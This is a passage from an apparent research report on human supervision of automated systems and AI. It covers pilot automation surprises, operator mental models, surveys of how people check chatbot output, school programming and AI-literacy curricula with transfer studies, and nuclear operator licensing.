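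Investigators also have months to study a few minutes. They can compare the flight recorder data with the cockpit conversation and find that the flaps went down just as the trouble stopped. The pilots were flying the aircraft and looking for a checklist at the time. Any claim that a better-informed crew would have made the connection is a judgment about a hypothetical crew. Simulators can test such claims to some extent, though pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

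Accident reports seldom include the faults that operators caught. Suppose that crews trained in how their system works meet 1,000 serious faults and catch 95% of them, while untrained crews meet 100 equally difficult faults and catch 80%. The trained crews would have 50 accidents and the untrained crews 20. Someone reading only the reports might conclude that the training was useless or harmful, although the untrained crews were four times as likely to miss a fault. To compare the groups fairly, a researcher would need to know how many faults each group met, but organisations rarely record a fault that an operator corrected in a minute.

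The crews at Davis-Besse and on the Lion Air flight from Bali dealt successfully with almost the same faults that other crews faced in accidents. Neither case is a fair comparison, because Davis-Besse was running at low power and the crew from Bali had an extra pilot. Still, they show that crews with similar formal training can reach different outcomes, so an accident alone cannot prove that the training made success impossible. In both cases, a clear account of what had happened could have helped the next crew, but it never reached them.

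The sources are uneven. The Kemeny Commission could question witnesses under oath, and the 2019 trial forced the Post Office to hand over documents it had kept from subpostmasters for years. For Natanz, there are only the work of outside analysts and what Iran has chosen to reveal. Reports on air accidents often list many contributing causes, and readers can pick the ones that suit them. In the Lion Air case, Albright could cite the pilots' training and Boeing's critics could cite the single sensor.

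All the cases are also famous, because the damage was great or the deception unusual. Presidential commissions do not investigate routine errors, such as a payments program counting an invoice twice. If a clerk spots and corrects such an error quickly, there may be no record of what she knew.

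## Surveys and field studies of how people check automated systems

Researchers can learn about errors that leave no record by asking the people who dealt with them or by watching those people at work. Some of the most detailed answers come from airline pilots, who spend much of a flight supervising a computer.

The flight management system steers an airliner along a route that the pilots type in. In some of its many modes it follows the whole route, and in others it holds a single heading, speed or altitude until the pilots change it. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) report sending a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied averaged 7,714 flight hours, including 944 on that aircraft. They said whether they agreed with two statements from an earlier survey by Earl Wiener.

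| Share who agreed | All who replied | Had flown a similarly computerised aircraft before (19 pilots) | Had not (104 pilots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things still happen that surprise me | 67% | 42% | 72% |
| There are still modes and features I don't understand | 45% | 11% | 54% |

Pilots' answers also varied with their time on the aircraft. Of the 37 pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the 737-300, 67% denied that there were modes they didn't understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

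Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to answer. About 90 pilots reported surprises, so the true share at the airline could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the pilots who didn't reply had been surprised, to 95%, if all of them had. In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, roughly 55% reported surprises and 20% reported modes they didn't understand, but those pilots were also volunteers. The percentages are therefore less useful than the incidents the pilots described.

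### What surprised the pilots

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did, but didn't change the cruise altitude they had entered in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the crew had worked out why and started the descent themselves, they were well above the planned path. The computer then put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. To prevent this, the crew had to know that the computer was still using the altitude they had entered, but not how it calculated the path.

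Thirty-eight reports concerned how the computer planned climbs and descents, and 28 concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For instance, if the aircraft's speed strayed too far while the computer was holding a fixed rate of climb, the computer switched modes by itself, which could change the rate of climb dramatically. Another 54 reports concerned the computer rejecting what pilots typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction, so even a pilot who had learned one version perfectly could have had this trouble. The message "Invalid Entry" didn't help pilots find the right format.

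Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft over 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon mastered the basic steps. In the later sessions, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal take-off and climb, but struggle to apply this to an abandoned take-off. Many could make the system work but could not explain why their input had produced the result.

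Airline flying experience did not necessarily close these gaps. Pilots tended to stick to a few familiar methods and "escape" to a simpler control panel when things became too complicated. That is sensible in a busy cockpit, but it removes much of the reason to learn the rest. The experienced pilots who reported fewer puzzling modes may have understood the system better, or may have become better at avoiding the parts they didn't understand.

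The missing knowledge resembles Kieras and Bovair's device model. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* similarly states that pilots don't need to know the engineering but must know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. This knowledge is only a framework, because pilots also have to keep track of what the system is doing from moment to moment. The crew that flew past its descent point could have known exactly how the computer used the cruise altitude and still have forgotten what they had entered.

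### The 2013 report on flight-deck automation

Twenty years later, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group studied the same problem for the Federal Aviation Administration. Two aviation committees, PARC and CAST, had set up the group, which was made up of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on 734 incident reports from 2001 to 2007, 26 accidents, observations of normal flights, and interviews with manufacturers and airlines.

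The group concluded that pilots regularly prevent trouble and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. Pilots usually manage equipment failures successfully, but a poor understanding of the system can make them less able to respond. The group was particularly concerned about failures that checklists cover only partly or not at all. Bainbridge makes a similar argument about unforeseen faults. The group also found that pilots sometimes lacked in-depth knowledge, confused one mode with another, and relied too much on automation or hesitated to step in.

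Some of the weaknesses concerned checking. A wrong entry could cause a serious deviation if the other pilot didn't catch it. Crews sometimes departed from standard procedures because the procedures didn't fit the situation, because they had no time, or because nothing bad seemed to happen when they left a step out. Most entries are right, so a supervisor can nearly always skip a check without consequences.

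The group found that closely connected systems, and features added to older aircraft, had increased how much pilots needed to know. It wanted airlines to teach pilots how the aircraft's systems depend on one another, and manufacturers to reduce the number of modes and make mode changes easier to notice.

Pilots choose which incidents to report, so the 734 incident reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. The group also complained that aviation collects very little information about what pilots do right. The group's own report does not give entirely independent support to the 1993 findings, because Sarter and Woods were members of the group.

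### Eight operators at their control panels

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, set out with Ron Besuijen and others to learn what petrochemical panel operators know about the plants they run. These operators monitor and adjust a plant from a control room. The researchers began by defining a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works. According to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, their field study of eight operators persuaded them that this was too narrow, and they extended the definition to cover four things. For a clerk who supervises a payments program, the four might be as follows:

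- how the system works. The program matches each invoice to an order and pays it if the amounts agree;
- how it fails. It misreads invoices that show two currencies;
- workarounds. The clerk enters those invoices by hand;
- confusions. New colleagues think that "approved" on the screen means that the money has gone out.

Klein told Farnam Street, a website that interviews experts, that his own idea of a mental model had also grown from how a thing works to include its limitations and how to get around them.

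Someone who designed the payments program would know the first item better than the clerk, but might never have come across the other three, which people learn by using the system or from colleagues who have used it. A course on the program's internals would leave them out unless the teacher had collected them from clerks like her. This fits the experiments on AI advice, which supported warning people about where a model fails.

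A study of eight operators in one industry can suggest what a supervisor's knowledge consists of, but not how much each part helps in catching faults. A workaround can also make matters worse. If the clerk enters the two-currency invoices by hand without reporting the problem, the vendor may never learn that the program misreads them, and the errors will return when she is on holiday.

### Checking what a chatbot says

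Pilots and panel operators have training and colleagues, but most people who use generative AI check it alone or not at all. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity, region and income. The researchers work for Google, which sells generative AI tools, and for the Ad Council Research Institute. The answers concern older and less accurate models than people use now.

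Seventy per cent of respondents thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% thought it never did. The survey included an open question about whether, why and how people checked the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the results with other sources, usually through a search engine or by following the links the AI gave. A few asked a second AI tool or a person who knew the subject. Some read the answer through and looked further only if something seemed wrong.

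Some people said they checked because they had caught the AI making an error before, such as citing a reference that didn't exist. Others checked when the task was important, when a client would see the result, or when their employer required it. About 11% said they checked if an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit misses convincing errors, which give no reason to check. If 100 of an AI system's 1,000 answers are wrong and 40 of those 100 look odd to the user, she will miss 60 errors even if she investigates every odd answer without making a mistake.

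Those who didn't check often said that the task was trivial or that checking would take away the time they had saved. Lack of time also came up in a survey of office and professional workers by Lee and others, which Kelley and colleagues cite. A lesson on how AI works would not give these people more time, but it might have helped the respondent who wrote, "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". That theory is false, and unlike the valve theory of the thermostat, it discourages people from checking, which is how they would discover the machine's faults. A language model can produce a false statement about a subject that its training text covered thoroughly, and it can misreport a correct web page that it has access to.

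The respondents asked for something more practical than theory. They disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes, which most already knew, and preferred being told to verify results. Several wanted to know how to verify quickly, and also how the system fails, in Klein's terms: how often the AI was wrong and on which subjects it was more reliable.

The survey measured what people said they did, without testing whether they did it or whether their checks found anything. Checking is also the respectable thing to report, so 75% may be too high.

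### How a good record discourages checking

One respondent checked at first but grew more trusting with use. Earlier research on automation, reviewed in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), likewise found that people monitor an aid less once it has proved reliable. It also found that people check an aid's advice more if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been told about them.

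Trattner proposes a simple formula for how reliable an aid seems to its user. Let *r* be the reliability that somebody has told her to expect, and let *k* be the number of cases that this statement is worth to her. After she has seen *n* answers, of which *m* turned out to be right,

perceived reliability = (*kr* + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

If a user has heard that the AI is right 90% of the time, and gives this the weight of 10 cases, then after 90 correct answers she will rate it at (9 + 90) / 100, or 99%, so the warning has little effect left on her estimate. Trattner has tested this theory only in simulations, and in his setting the user always learns whether the answer was right.

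At work she often misses errors, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that 10 of her first 100 answers are wrong and she notices only 2 of them. If she counts the other 98 as right, the formula gives (9 + 98) / 110, or about 97%, though the AI was right only 90% of the time, as the warning said. The less she checks, the more reliable the AI seems, and the less reason she sees to check. Occasionally checking answers that look right would counter this by revealing some of the errors she misses.

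### Why people misjudge what they understand

Several of these studies depend on people's own estimates of how well they understand a system. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments that show why such estimates are unreliable. They asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a helicopter. The students then explained in writing, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and answered a question that tested their understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell.

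Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller, or absent, when they asked about capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as baking biscuits. People seem to know fairly well whether they can name a capital or follow a recipe, but they mistake a rough idea of a mechanism for an explanation of it. They also found that people were more overconfident about devices with a larger share of visible parts, perhaps because people confuse what they could work out by looking with what they already know. Sarter and Woods expected pilots to overestimate their knowledge because the flight computer gave them so little feedback about what it was doing.

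A pilot who says he understands every mode may be right, or he may never have had to explain one. Self-ratings of AI literacy have the same defect. In the LLMimic experiment, they did not predict who gave in to the persuasive agents.

Two studies may also seem to conflict because one measured willingness to use AI and the other measured how accurately people judged their own performance. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They attribute this to a sense that AI is magical, which knowledge reduces. This finding seems to support teaching people how AI works, while the other study's seems to count against it. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 logic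 questions from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants overestimated their scores by about four questions on average, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

Tully's group tested what people knew about AI, whereas Fernandes's group asked people to rate their own AI literacy. People who rate their literacy highly may simply be confident, and so also overrate their answers to the logic questions. Fernandes's result is therefore a reason to distrust self-ratings, but only weak evidence that real knowledge of AI makes people overconfident. Tully's result is also limited, because people who are less willing to use AI aren't necessarily better at catching its errors.

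Asking people to predict what a system will do in a particular case is a better test of their understanding. For example, an examiner could ask a pilot what the computer will do at the descent point if the crew has levelled off early, and then run the simulator to check the answer.

### What else the better informed have in common

Even with a good test of knowledge, researchers would still have to work out whether the knowledge made people check more, because people who know a lot about AI also tend to differ from others in their work, education and reasons for using it.

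Suppose a survey covers 100 accountants and 100 casual users, and that 80 of the accountants and 20 of the casual users have learned how AI works. Suppose too that 90% of the accountants check the AI's answers, because their clients would complain about errors, and that 30% of the casual users do. Finally, suppose that knowing how AI works makes no difference to checking in either group.

| | Know how AI works | Do not |
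|---|---|---|
| Accountants who check | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Casual users who check | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Everyone who checks | 78 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would find that informed people were nearly twice as likely to check, and might recommend a course that would have no effect.

Kelley and colleagues adjusted for people's use of AI, their excitement and concern about it, and how useful they found it. After this adjustment, people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often made mistakes, and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results highly, compared with people who were unfamiliar with it. They may have learned which results deserved trust, or they may tend to give firm answers to survey questions. The researchers measured neither, so their adjustment cannot distinguish between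 these explanations.

People may also learn how a system works because they have started checking it. Someone embarrassed in front of a client by a chatbot's mistake may start checking its answers and then read about why chatbots produce made-up references. She would appear in a survey as a well-informed person who checks, although she started checking before she was well informed. Among pilots, those who found the flight computer baffling may have moved to another aircraft before they reached 1,200 hours, which would make it look as if the remaining pilots had learned from experience. Testing the same pilots at intervals from their first month on the aircraft would show how much each of them had learned.

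## School programming courses and whether the knowledge carries over

A school programming course reaches people who would never sign up for one as adults, but it comes years before anyone knows what they will supervise. A 12-year-old who will one day approve payments can't study a payments program that nobody has written yet. Learning to write a program that draws a square will help her as a supervisor only if the knowledge carries over to a very different system.

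### What England requires

In September 2014 England became one of the first countries to make programming compulsory from the age of five. Under the *National curriculum in England* (2013), children aged five to seven write and debug simple programs and predict what a program will do. From seven to 11 they learn to "detect and correct errors in algorithms and programs". From 11 to 14 they use at least two programming languages, one of them text-based, and learn how a computer stores and carries out instructions. Schools must teach all pupils aged 14 to 16 to develop their knowledge of computer science and their problem-solving skills, and must give them the chance to study parts of the subject in more depth, but the requirements for this age group don't mention programming.

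Some of the document's aims are close to supervision. Pupils should be able to evaluate "new or unfamiliar technologies", understand how a search engine selects and ranks its results, and "be discerning in evaluating digital content". But the errors they must find are in algorithms and programs. The document does not mention machine learning, so a pupil could meet every requirement without learning that an AI model gets its parameters from data.

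The government is revising the curriculum. In November 2025, after a review led by Becky Francis, it said that a broader computing qualification would replace the computer science exam that some pupils take at 16, and that schools would begin teaching the new curriculum in 2028. It announced no plan to drop programming.

### AI literacy without compulsory programming

The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, published a framework for AI literacy called *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). It lists 19 competences for primary and secondary pupils. Schools do not have to adopt it.

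Three of the competences directly concern supervision. Pupils should be able to decide "whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected", which is close to a definition of appropriate reliance. They should monitor their use of AI as they work on a problem, and the most advanced pupils set checkpoints and change the division of work if the results fall short. They should also evaluate AI systems with test cases and expected outcomes, a skill that would have helped the clerk whose five-line program discarded one of two equal invoices.

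None of the 19 competences requires pupils to write code. In one suggested project, pupils design a light that responds to movement, but an AI coding assistant drafts the program. Even the most technical group of competences, "Shape AI", relies on activities such as reading a model card, a short document describing a model's training data, intended uses and limits.

The suggested exercises in judging AI output depend heavily on knowing the subject. Pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has shown them. They check AI restaurant recommendations for visitors to their home town against other sources, then against their own knowledge of the place. Older pupils check AI accounts of a historical event against primary or secondary sources.

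The framework also links each competence to items of background knowledge. The items for judging outputs cover what AI can and can't do, and how hard it is to tell what it makes up from facts. How machines learn from data comes under other competences, such as choosing between a system with fixed rules and one trained on examples. This fits the experiments on AI advice, in which warnings about where a model fails helped more than explanations of how it works. The full German edition, OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), says that some algorithms are difficult or even impossible to explain.

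PISA plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029. The first draft of the test's framework, in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), includes the ability to "critically assess the purpose, bias, relevance, and credibility" of media content, whether people or AI produced it. In a sample task, a pupil receives instructions through a chat tool, reads a news page and opens more tabs to look for other sources. This tests an important kind of checking, but the pupil knows there is something to assess and does not have to notice a rare fault in a system that has worked all morning.

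The draft also cites research suggesting that people who have seen common manipulation tactics in advance can resist them better. But in a 2023 reanalysis, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that people who had played games designed to build this resistance became more likely to call news false, but no better at telling false news from true. The clerk who became suspicious of all the AI's advice had a similar problem. A test for schools should therefore include plenty of accurate material and count how much of it pupils wrongly reject.

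A second international test places AI near programming, whereas the first treats it as part of the media. According to the IEA (2025), an association that runs comparative studies of schools, its 2028 survey of 13- and 14-year-olds will include AI tasks in the section on computational thinking. Computational thinking means expressing problems in a form that a computer can help solve. That section was optional for countries in 2023 and will be compulsory in 2028.

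### From an Hour of Code to an Hour of AI

Code.org, the charity behind much of the campaign to teach coding, has also changed its emphasis. It replaced its annual Hour of Code with the Hour of AI in December 2025 and renamed itself CodeAI in June 2026. The Hour of AI aims to give everyone "the opportunity to understand, explore, and create with artificial intelligence". THE Journal's *Code.org Reinvents Hour of Code as Hour of AI* (2025) describes an activity in which pupils use code and AI tools to design dancers and remix music. The old coding activities remain available, according to CSforALL's *FAQs*.

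Its chief executive, Karim Meghji, defended the change in an interview for *Momentum Builds to Expand Coding Education to Learning About AI* (Langreo, 2026). He said pupils would still learn "how code works so that you can evaluate AI outputs", and would also learn what happens inside a model between a question and its answer. He compared current practice to handing pupils the keys to a car without teaching them how it works or the rules of the road.

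The comparison with driving lessons only partly supports him. Learner drivers need to know what the brake does, how far the car travels before it stops, and who has priority at a junction. Most never learn how the engine works and leave engine faults to a garage. A driving course mostly teaches procedures and gives practice, with a little about how the car behaves, so the comparison is a better argument for teaching people to use AI carefully than for teaching them its mathematics.

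| | What pupils should learn to judge | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| England's curriculum | Errors in programs; digital content | Compulsory from five to 14 |
| OECD and European Union framework | Whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output | Not required |
| PISA 2029 draft | Purpose, bias, relevance and credibility of media content | Not part of the definition |
| Hour of AI and CodeAI's courses | AI outputs | Still taught, alongside lessons on AI |

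### Children who learned Logo

If programming teaches a general habit of careful thinking, the English approach might prepare supervisors even though it leaves out machine learning. Papert had hoped Logo would teach such a habit, and the psychologists Roy Pea and Midian Kurland of Bank Street College in New York were among the first to look for evidence that programming did so.

In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984), Pea and Kurland compared children aged 8 to 12 who had spent roughly 30 hours programming in Logo over a school year with children of the same age who had not. They tested planning because a programmer has to work out the order of the steps in advance. Each child received a map of a classroom and a list of chores, such as watering the plants, and had to plan the shortest route for doing them all. Children could revise their plans, which let the researchers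 see whether the programmers improved theirs more.

The programmers planned no better than the others. Pea and Kurland repeated the study with more structured Logo teaching and a computer-based planning task that more closely resembled programming, and again found no advantage.

In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking* (1987), Papert objected that researchers were testing Logo as if it were a drug with a fixed effect, when its results would depend on what teachers and children did with it. He had a point, since 30 hours of loosely guided programming is a weak version of what he proposed. But his reply also weakens the case for a national requirement. If the benefit depends on an unusual classroom culture, a government can't produce it by adding programming to the timetable.

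The children had also learned less programming than their teachers might have assumed. Pea later described a common mistake he called the "superbug", in which beginners write programs as if a hidden mind in the computer could work out what they mean. A child with this belief may leave out a step because it seems obvious. Pupils who have not understood how a program runs have little to transfer, so the Logo studies are better evidence about typical school teaching than about what a competent programmer can do.

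A more encouraging result came from teaching a narrower skill directly. David Klahr and Sharon McCoy Carver (1988), in *Cognitive Objectives in a Logo Debugging Curriculum*, taught children aged eight to 11 a procedure for finding faults:

1. Compare what the program did with what it should have done, and describe the difference.
2. Think of errors that could cause a difference of that kind.
3. Work out which part of the program is likely to contain the error, and look there first.
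4. Correct the error and run the program again.

Afterwards the children became better at correcting written directions unrelated to computers, such as instructions for arranging furniture, and searched them more selectively. Shepherd's trainees in chemical plants learned a similar method.

This study was small, and the children knew that the directions had produced the wrong result. It therefore tested whether they could diagnose an error but not whether they could notice one, which is often the harder part of a supervisor's job. Still, it suggests that if schools want pupils to find faults in things other than programs, they should teach fault-finding explicitly and not expect pupils to pick it up just from writing programs.

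### What 105 studies found

By 2019 researchers had published enough studies for a proper summary. Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 539 results from 105 studies. They expressed each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how widely individual scores typically vary:

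*g* = (average of the programming group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Suppose a test's standard deviation is 10 points. If the programmers average 55 and the comparison group averages 50, *g* is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer would do better than about 69% of the comparison group.

| | Effect size | Range consistent with the data | Share of the comparison group that the average programmer would outscore |
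|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer: skills close to programming | 0.75 | 0.39 to 1.11 | 77% |
| Far transfer: other skills, such as mathematics | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.59 | 68% |
| All results | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 69% |

An effect of 0.47 on skills outside programming is substantial for a school subject, and it contradicts the claim that nothing carries over. Gains were largest in creative thinking and mathematics, and smallest in general school achievement and literacy.

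Much of the advantage may come from something other than programming. Scherer and colleagues found significantly larger effects in studies whose comparison group received no special teaching than in studies that taught the comparison group something else. Pupils on a new course get extra attention, a change from routine and perhaps an enthusiastic teacher, any of which could raise their scores. For a school choosing between programming and another hour of mathematics, only the studies that taught the comparison group something else are relevant. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that disappointing results were less likely to appear in journals.

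Mark Boylan, Sean Demack and colleagues (2018) evaluated *ScratchMaths*, a two-year programme in which pupils aged nine to 11 learned mathematical ideas by programming, through a randomised trial in more than 100 English schools. Pupils who took the programme did slightly better than the comparison group on a test of computational thinking after the first year, but no better in the national mathematics tests at the end. In this trial, programming helped with a closely related skill but the benefit did not carry over to mathematics, although the lessons were designed to connect the two subjects.

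Scherer and colleagues did not include catching a machine's mistakes among the skills they grouped under far transfer. Reasoning and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) might help with that, but someone who reasons well in a quiet classroom may still approve the hundredth payment of the afternoon without reading it. The effect sizes would imply better supervision only if gains on reasoning tests also carried over to the job, which these studies did not test.

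### Pupils judging AI answers

In *Investigating Middle School Students Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT for Science Investigation* (2025), Rania Abdelghani and colleagues had 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 solve science problems with ChatGPT. Many pupils relied on it too much and had trouble judging the quality of its answers, even in areas where they said they knew a lot. Pupils who claimed to understand ChatGPT well tended to be worse at evaluating its answers, which is another reason to distrust people's ratings of their own AI literacy. Pupils with better metacognitive skills tended to be better at it. Neither finding shows what effect a lesson would have had.

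Aayushi Dangol and colleagues (2025), in *"AI Just Keeps Guessing"*, used visual puzzles that children could solve and generative AI often couldn't. In design sessions with 21 children aged six to 11, they studied how the children spotted and responded to the AI's errors. The children could see that an answer was wrong without understanding anything about the model, but a pupil who asks a chatbot about a war she has never studied can't check the answer that way. The study did not compare children who had taken lessons with those who had not.

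No study in this section measures supervision. Neither the Logo experiments nor the chatbot studies put pupils in charge of a system that usually worked and counted the faults they caught and their false alarms. For adult courses, the European think tank interface finds no published proof that any AI literacy programme achieves what the EU's AI Act requires of staff training.

A direct test would be practical. Researchers could randomly assign classes to 20 hours of lessons on programming, on how AI works and fails, or on the subject the AI will be used for. Six months later, all the pupils would check the same set of AI answers, most of them correct. The third group is essential because the framework's exercises suggest that knowing the subject may help pupils catch more errors than knowing how software or AI works.

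### Teachers, devices and who misses out

Teaching everyone how software and AI work would also require enough teachers. In *After the Reboot* (2017), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, examined English computing education three years after programming became compulsory. More than half of schools did not offer the computer science examination at 16, and only about one in five of the pupils who took it were girls. From 2012 to 2017, the government met only 68% of its recruitment target for computing teacher training. Academies, which are state schools outside local-authority control, did not have to follow the national curriculum. These figures are nearly a decade old, but they show that what pupils are taught can fall well short of what the law requires.

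Teachers face a similar problem with AI. The OECD and European Union cite a 2024 international survey in which about one teacher in three used AI, and three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Nearly 40% had received some training. Even fewer may be ready to teach about AI, because explaining to a class why a chatbot invents references is harder than planning a lesson with one.

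In the United States, CodeAI's *New Data* (2026) reports that 84% of students use AI, while 16% of high school leaders say that all their students learn about it. Only 14 states require any course in AI or computer science for graduation. CodeAI has an interest in showing a large gap because it supplies courses to fill it. Its announcement attributes the survey data to 666 high school students, who can't be the source of the figure about school leaders. The 33 million people it says took part in the Hour of AI have shown interest, but an hour allows only a short introduction.

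Schools with few computers are likely to fall further behind if good lessons depend on equipment. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that many schools lack devices and that many teacher-training programmes leave the subject out. The framework partly addresses the shortage of devices by including activities that need no computer. In one, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish according to rules from the class. When a picture fits none of the rules, the robot cannot sort it, and the class discusses whether a system that had learned from examples would do better. The activity teaches a distinction that matters to a supervisor: a system with fixed rules fails on cases its rules omit, whereas a trained model will usually give an answer anyway.

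### Hours and what they displace

An hour of computing a week, for 38 weeks a year from the age of five to 14, takes up 342 hours that could go to mathematics, reading, science or a foreign language. Some of those other lessons would also help pupils become good supervisors, so losing them offsets part of any benefit from the computing lessons. A pupil who is weak at percentages will not notice that an AI system has calculated a discount wrongly, however well she understands its training.

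*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* is meant to avoid this choice. Rowe (2026), announcing the final version of the framework in a post of the same name, reports that the people consulted wanted material that teachers could use in existing lessons, not an additional subject. A history teacher can set an exercise on checking an AI account of a battle and still teach the battle. But if every subject is supposed to cover AI, nobody in particular is responsible for it. Each teacher may assume that another has covered it, and most have had no training.

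Teaching everyone is also inefficient if only a few will use what they learn. Suppose 100 pupils each spend 40 hours on programming, and 20 of them later supervise systems where it helps. That is 4,000 pupil-hours, or 200 for each person who benefits. An employer could instead train those 20 for a week each on the system they use. This would take about 800 hours and give them the specific knowledge that the reactor operators and pilots lacked.

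That calculation changes if most of the 100 will supervise AI in some way. People ask chatbots about tax and medicines at home, where no employer will train them, so school may be the only place where anyone teaches them to check the answers. But the systems they use at home rarely show them code, so this is a stronger argument for lessons in judging AI output than for compulsory programming.

### Which lessons last

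Courses on technology go out of date quickly. Meghji told Langreo that his computer science course had covered memory management (deciding where a program keeps its data), but that today's courses leave it out because engineers no longer need it. England's 2013 curriculum did not include machine learning, and pupils who started under it at five left compulsory schooling after AI systems had begun writing much of the world's new code. Warnings about where a system fails have the best experimental support, but they are also the content most likely to go out of date. A lesson on a particular chatbot's weaknesses, for example, may be wrong by the following term.

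Defenders of computing lessons reply, with good evidence, that the basic ideas last much longer than the tools. English children learn "sequence, selection, and repetition", which means doing steps in order, choosing between them and repeating them. Logo programmers used all three in the 1970s, and almost any program that an AI system writes today uses them too. Meghji also expects computational thinking to last while the rest of the syllabus changes. Testing a system on cases with known answers and the arithmetic of false alarms are at least as durable.

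A lasting idea about computing can still mislead people when they apply it to AI. Five-year-olds in England learn that "programs execute by following precise and unambiguous instructions". This is true of the program that runs a language model, but it is a poor guide to what the model will answer. A pupil who expects a chatbot to behave like her own programs may test it once, get the right answer and assume that it will always give that answer. The framework includes the necessary correction that an AI system can respond differently to the same input.

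A child with Pea's superbug, the belief that the computer understood what she meant, soon found out that Logo didn't, because the turtle went the wrong way. A language model usually makes a reasonable guess at what a vague request means, so the same belief now works most of the time, and the wrong guesses may look just as convincing as the right ones. Writing a few programs by hand would show a child what a machine does with an instruction when it makes no guesses. No transfer study has tested whether she would remember this years later, when a chatbot guesses wrongly.

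## What operator licences and AI law require supervisors to know

An authority that licenses a reactor operator knows exactly which system the operator will supervise, while a school can't know this about its pupils. An American operator's licence is for a particular power station, so the examiners can ask about that station's own pumps, valves and alarms. Airline pilots also have to study the systems of the aircraft they fly, while car drivers learn almost nothing about what is under the bonnet. The European Union's AI Act now has rules for people who supervise AI at work, but these rules require far less knowledge of the internals than a reactor licence does.

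### Reactor operators

Part 55 of the American nuclear regulations lists 14 subjects for an operator's written examination. Some are principles, such as how a chain reaction grows, heat transfer and thermodynamics. Others amount to a detailed device model of the plant, covering the core, the cooling and emergency systems, and the signals and failure modes of the safety equipment. The list also includes radiation safety and the procedures for normal operation and emergencies, but not the program code of the plant's computers.

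The station-specific paper has 75 multiple-choice questions for operators and another 25 for senior operators, who direct the others. The pass mark is 80%. Candidates must also pass an operating test, in which examiners walk them through the plant, ask them to carry out or explain particular tasks, and watch them deal with faults on a simulator.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up its own institute, which began to accredit training programmes, and in 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to improve the rules on training. The method that spread is called the systems approach to training, and the regulations define it in five steps:

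1. Analyse the job.
2. Work out from the analysis what trainees should be able to do.
3. Design and run the training to meet those objectives.
4. Test whether trainees have met them.
5. Check how trained people perform at work, and revise the training.

The NRC wrote this approach into its rules for operators in 1987, and in 1993 extended it to nine other groups of plant workers, including maintenance and chemistry technicians. Courses now include theory only when a task requires it. For example, operators learn how pressure affects boiling point because they must judge whether the cooling water is boiling. This rules out the kind of lecture Shepherd complained about, which taught a diluted version of the designers' chemistry. The method's weakness is that an analyst can list only the tasks that somebody has thought of. The compulsory theory questions and the simulator faults partly make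 up for this.

Other changes after 1979 reduced how much operators had to work out for themselves. Under the old emergency procedures, a crew had to identify the type of accident before it could choose the right instructions. The new procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so the crew can protect the core before anyone knows what has broken. The NRC also required each plant to have a shift technical adviser, someone trained in engineering who could reach the control room within ten minutes. It considered requiring senior operators to have university degrees, but in 1989 decided only to encourage this.

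A licence lasts six years, during which operators take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep the licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of regular practice, though an operator may have little to do during a quiet shift at an automatic plant.

### Airline pilots

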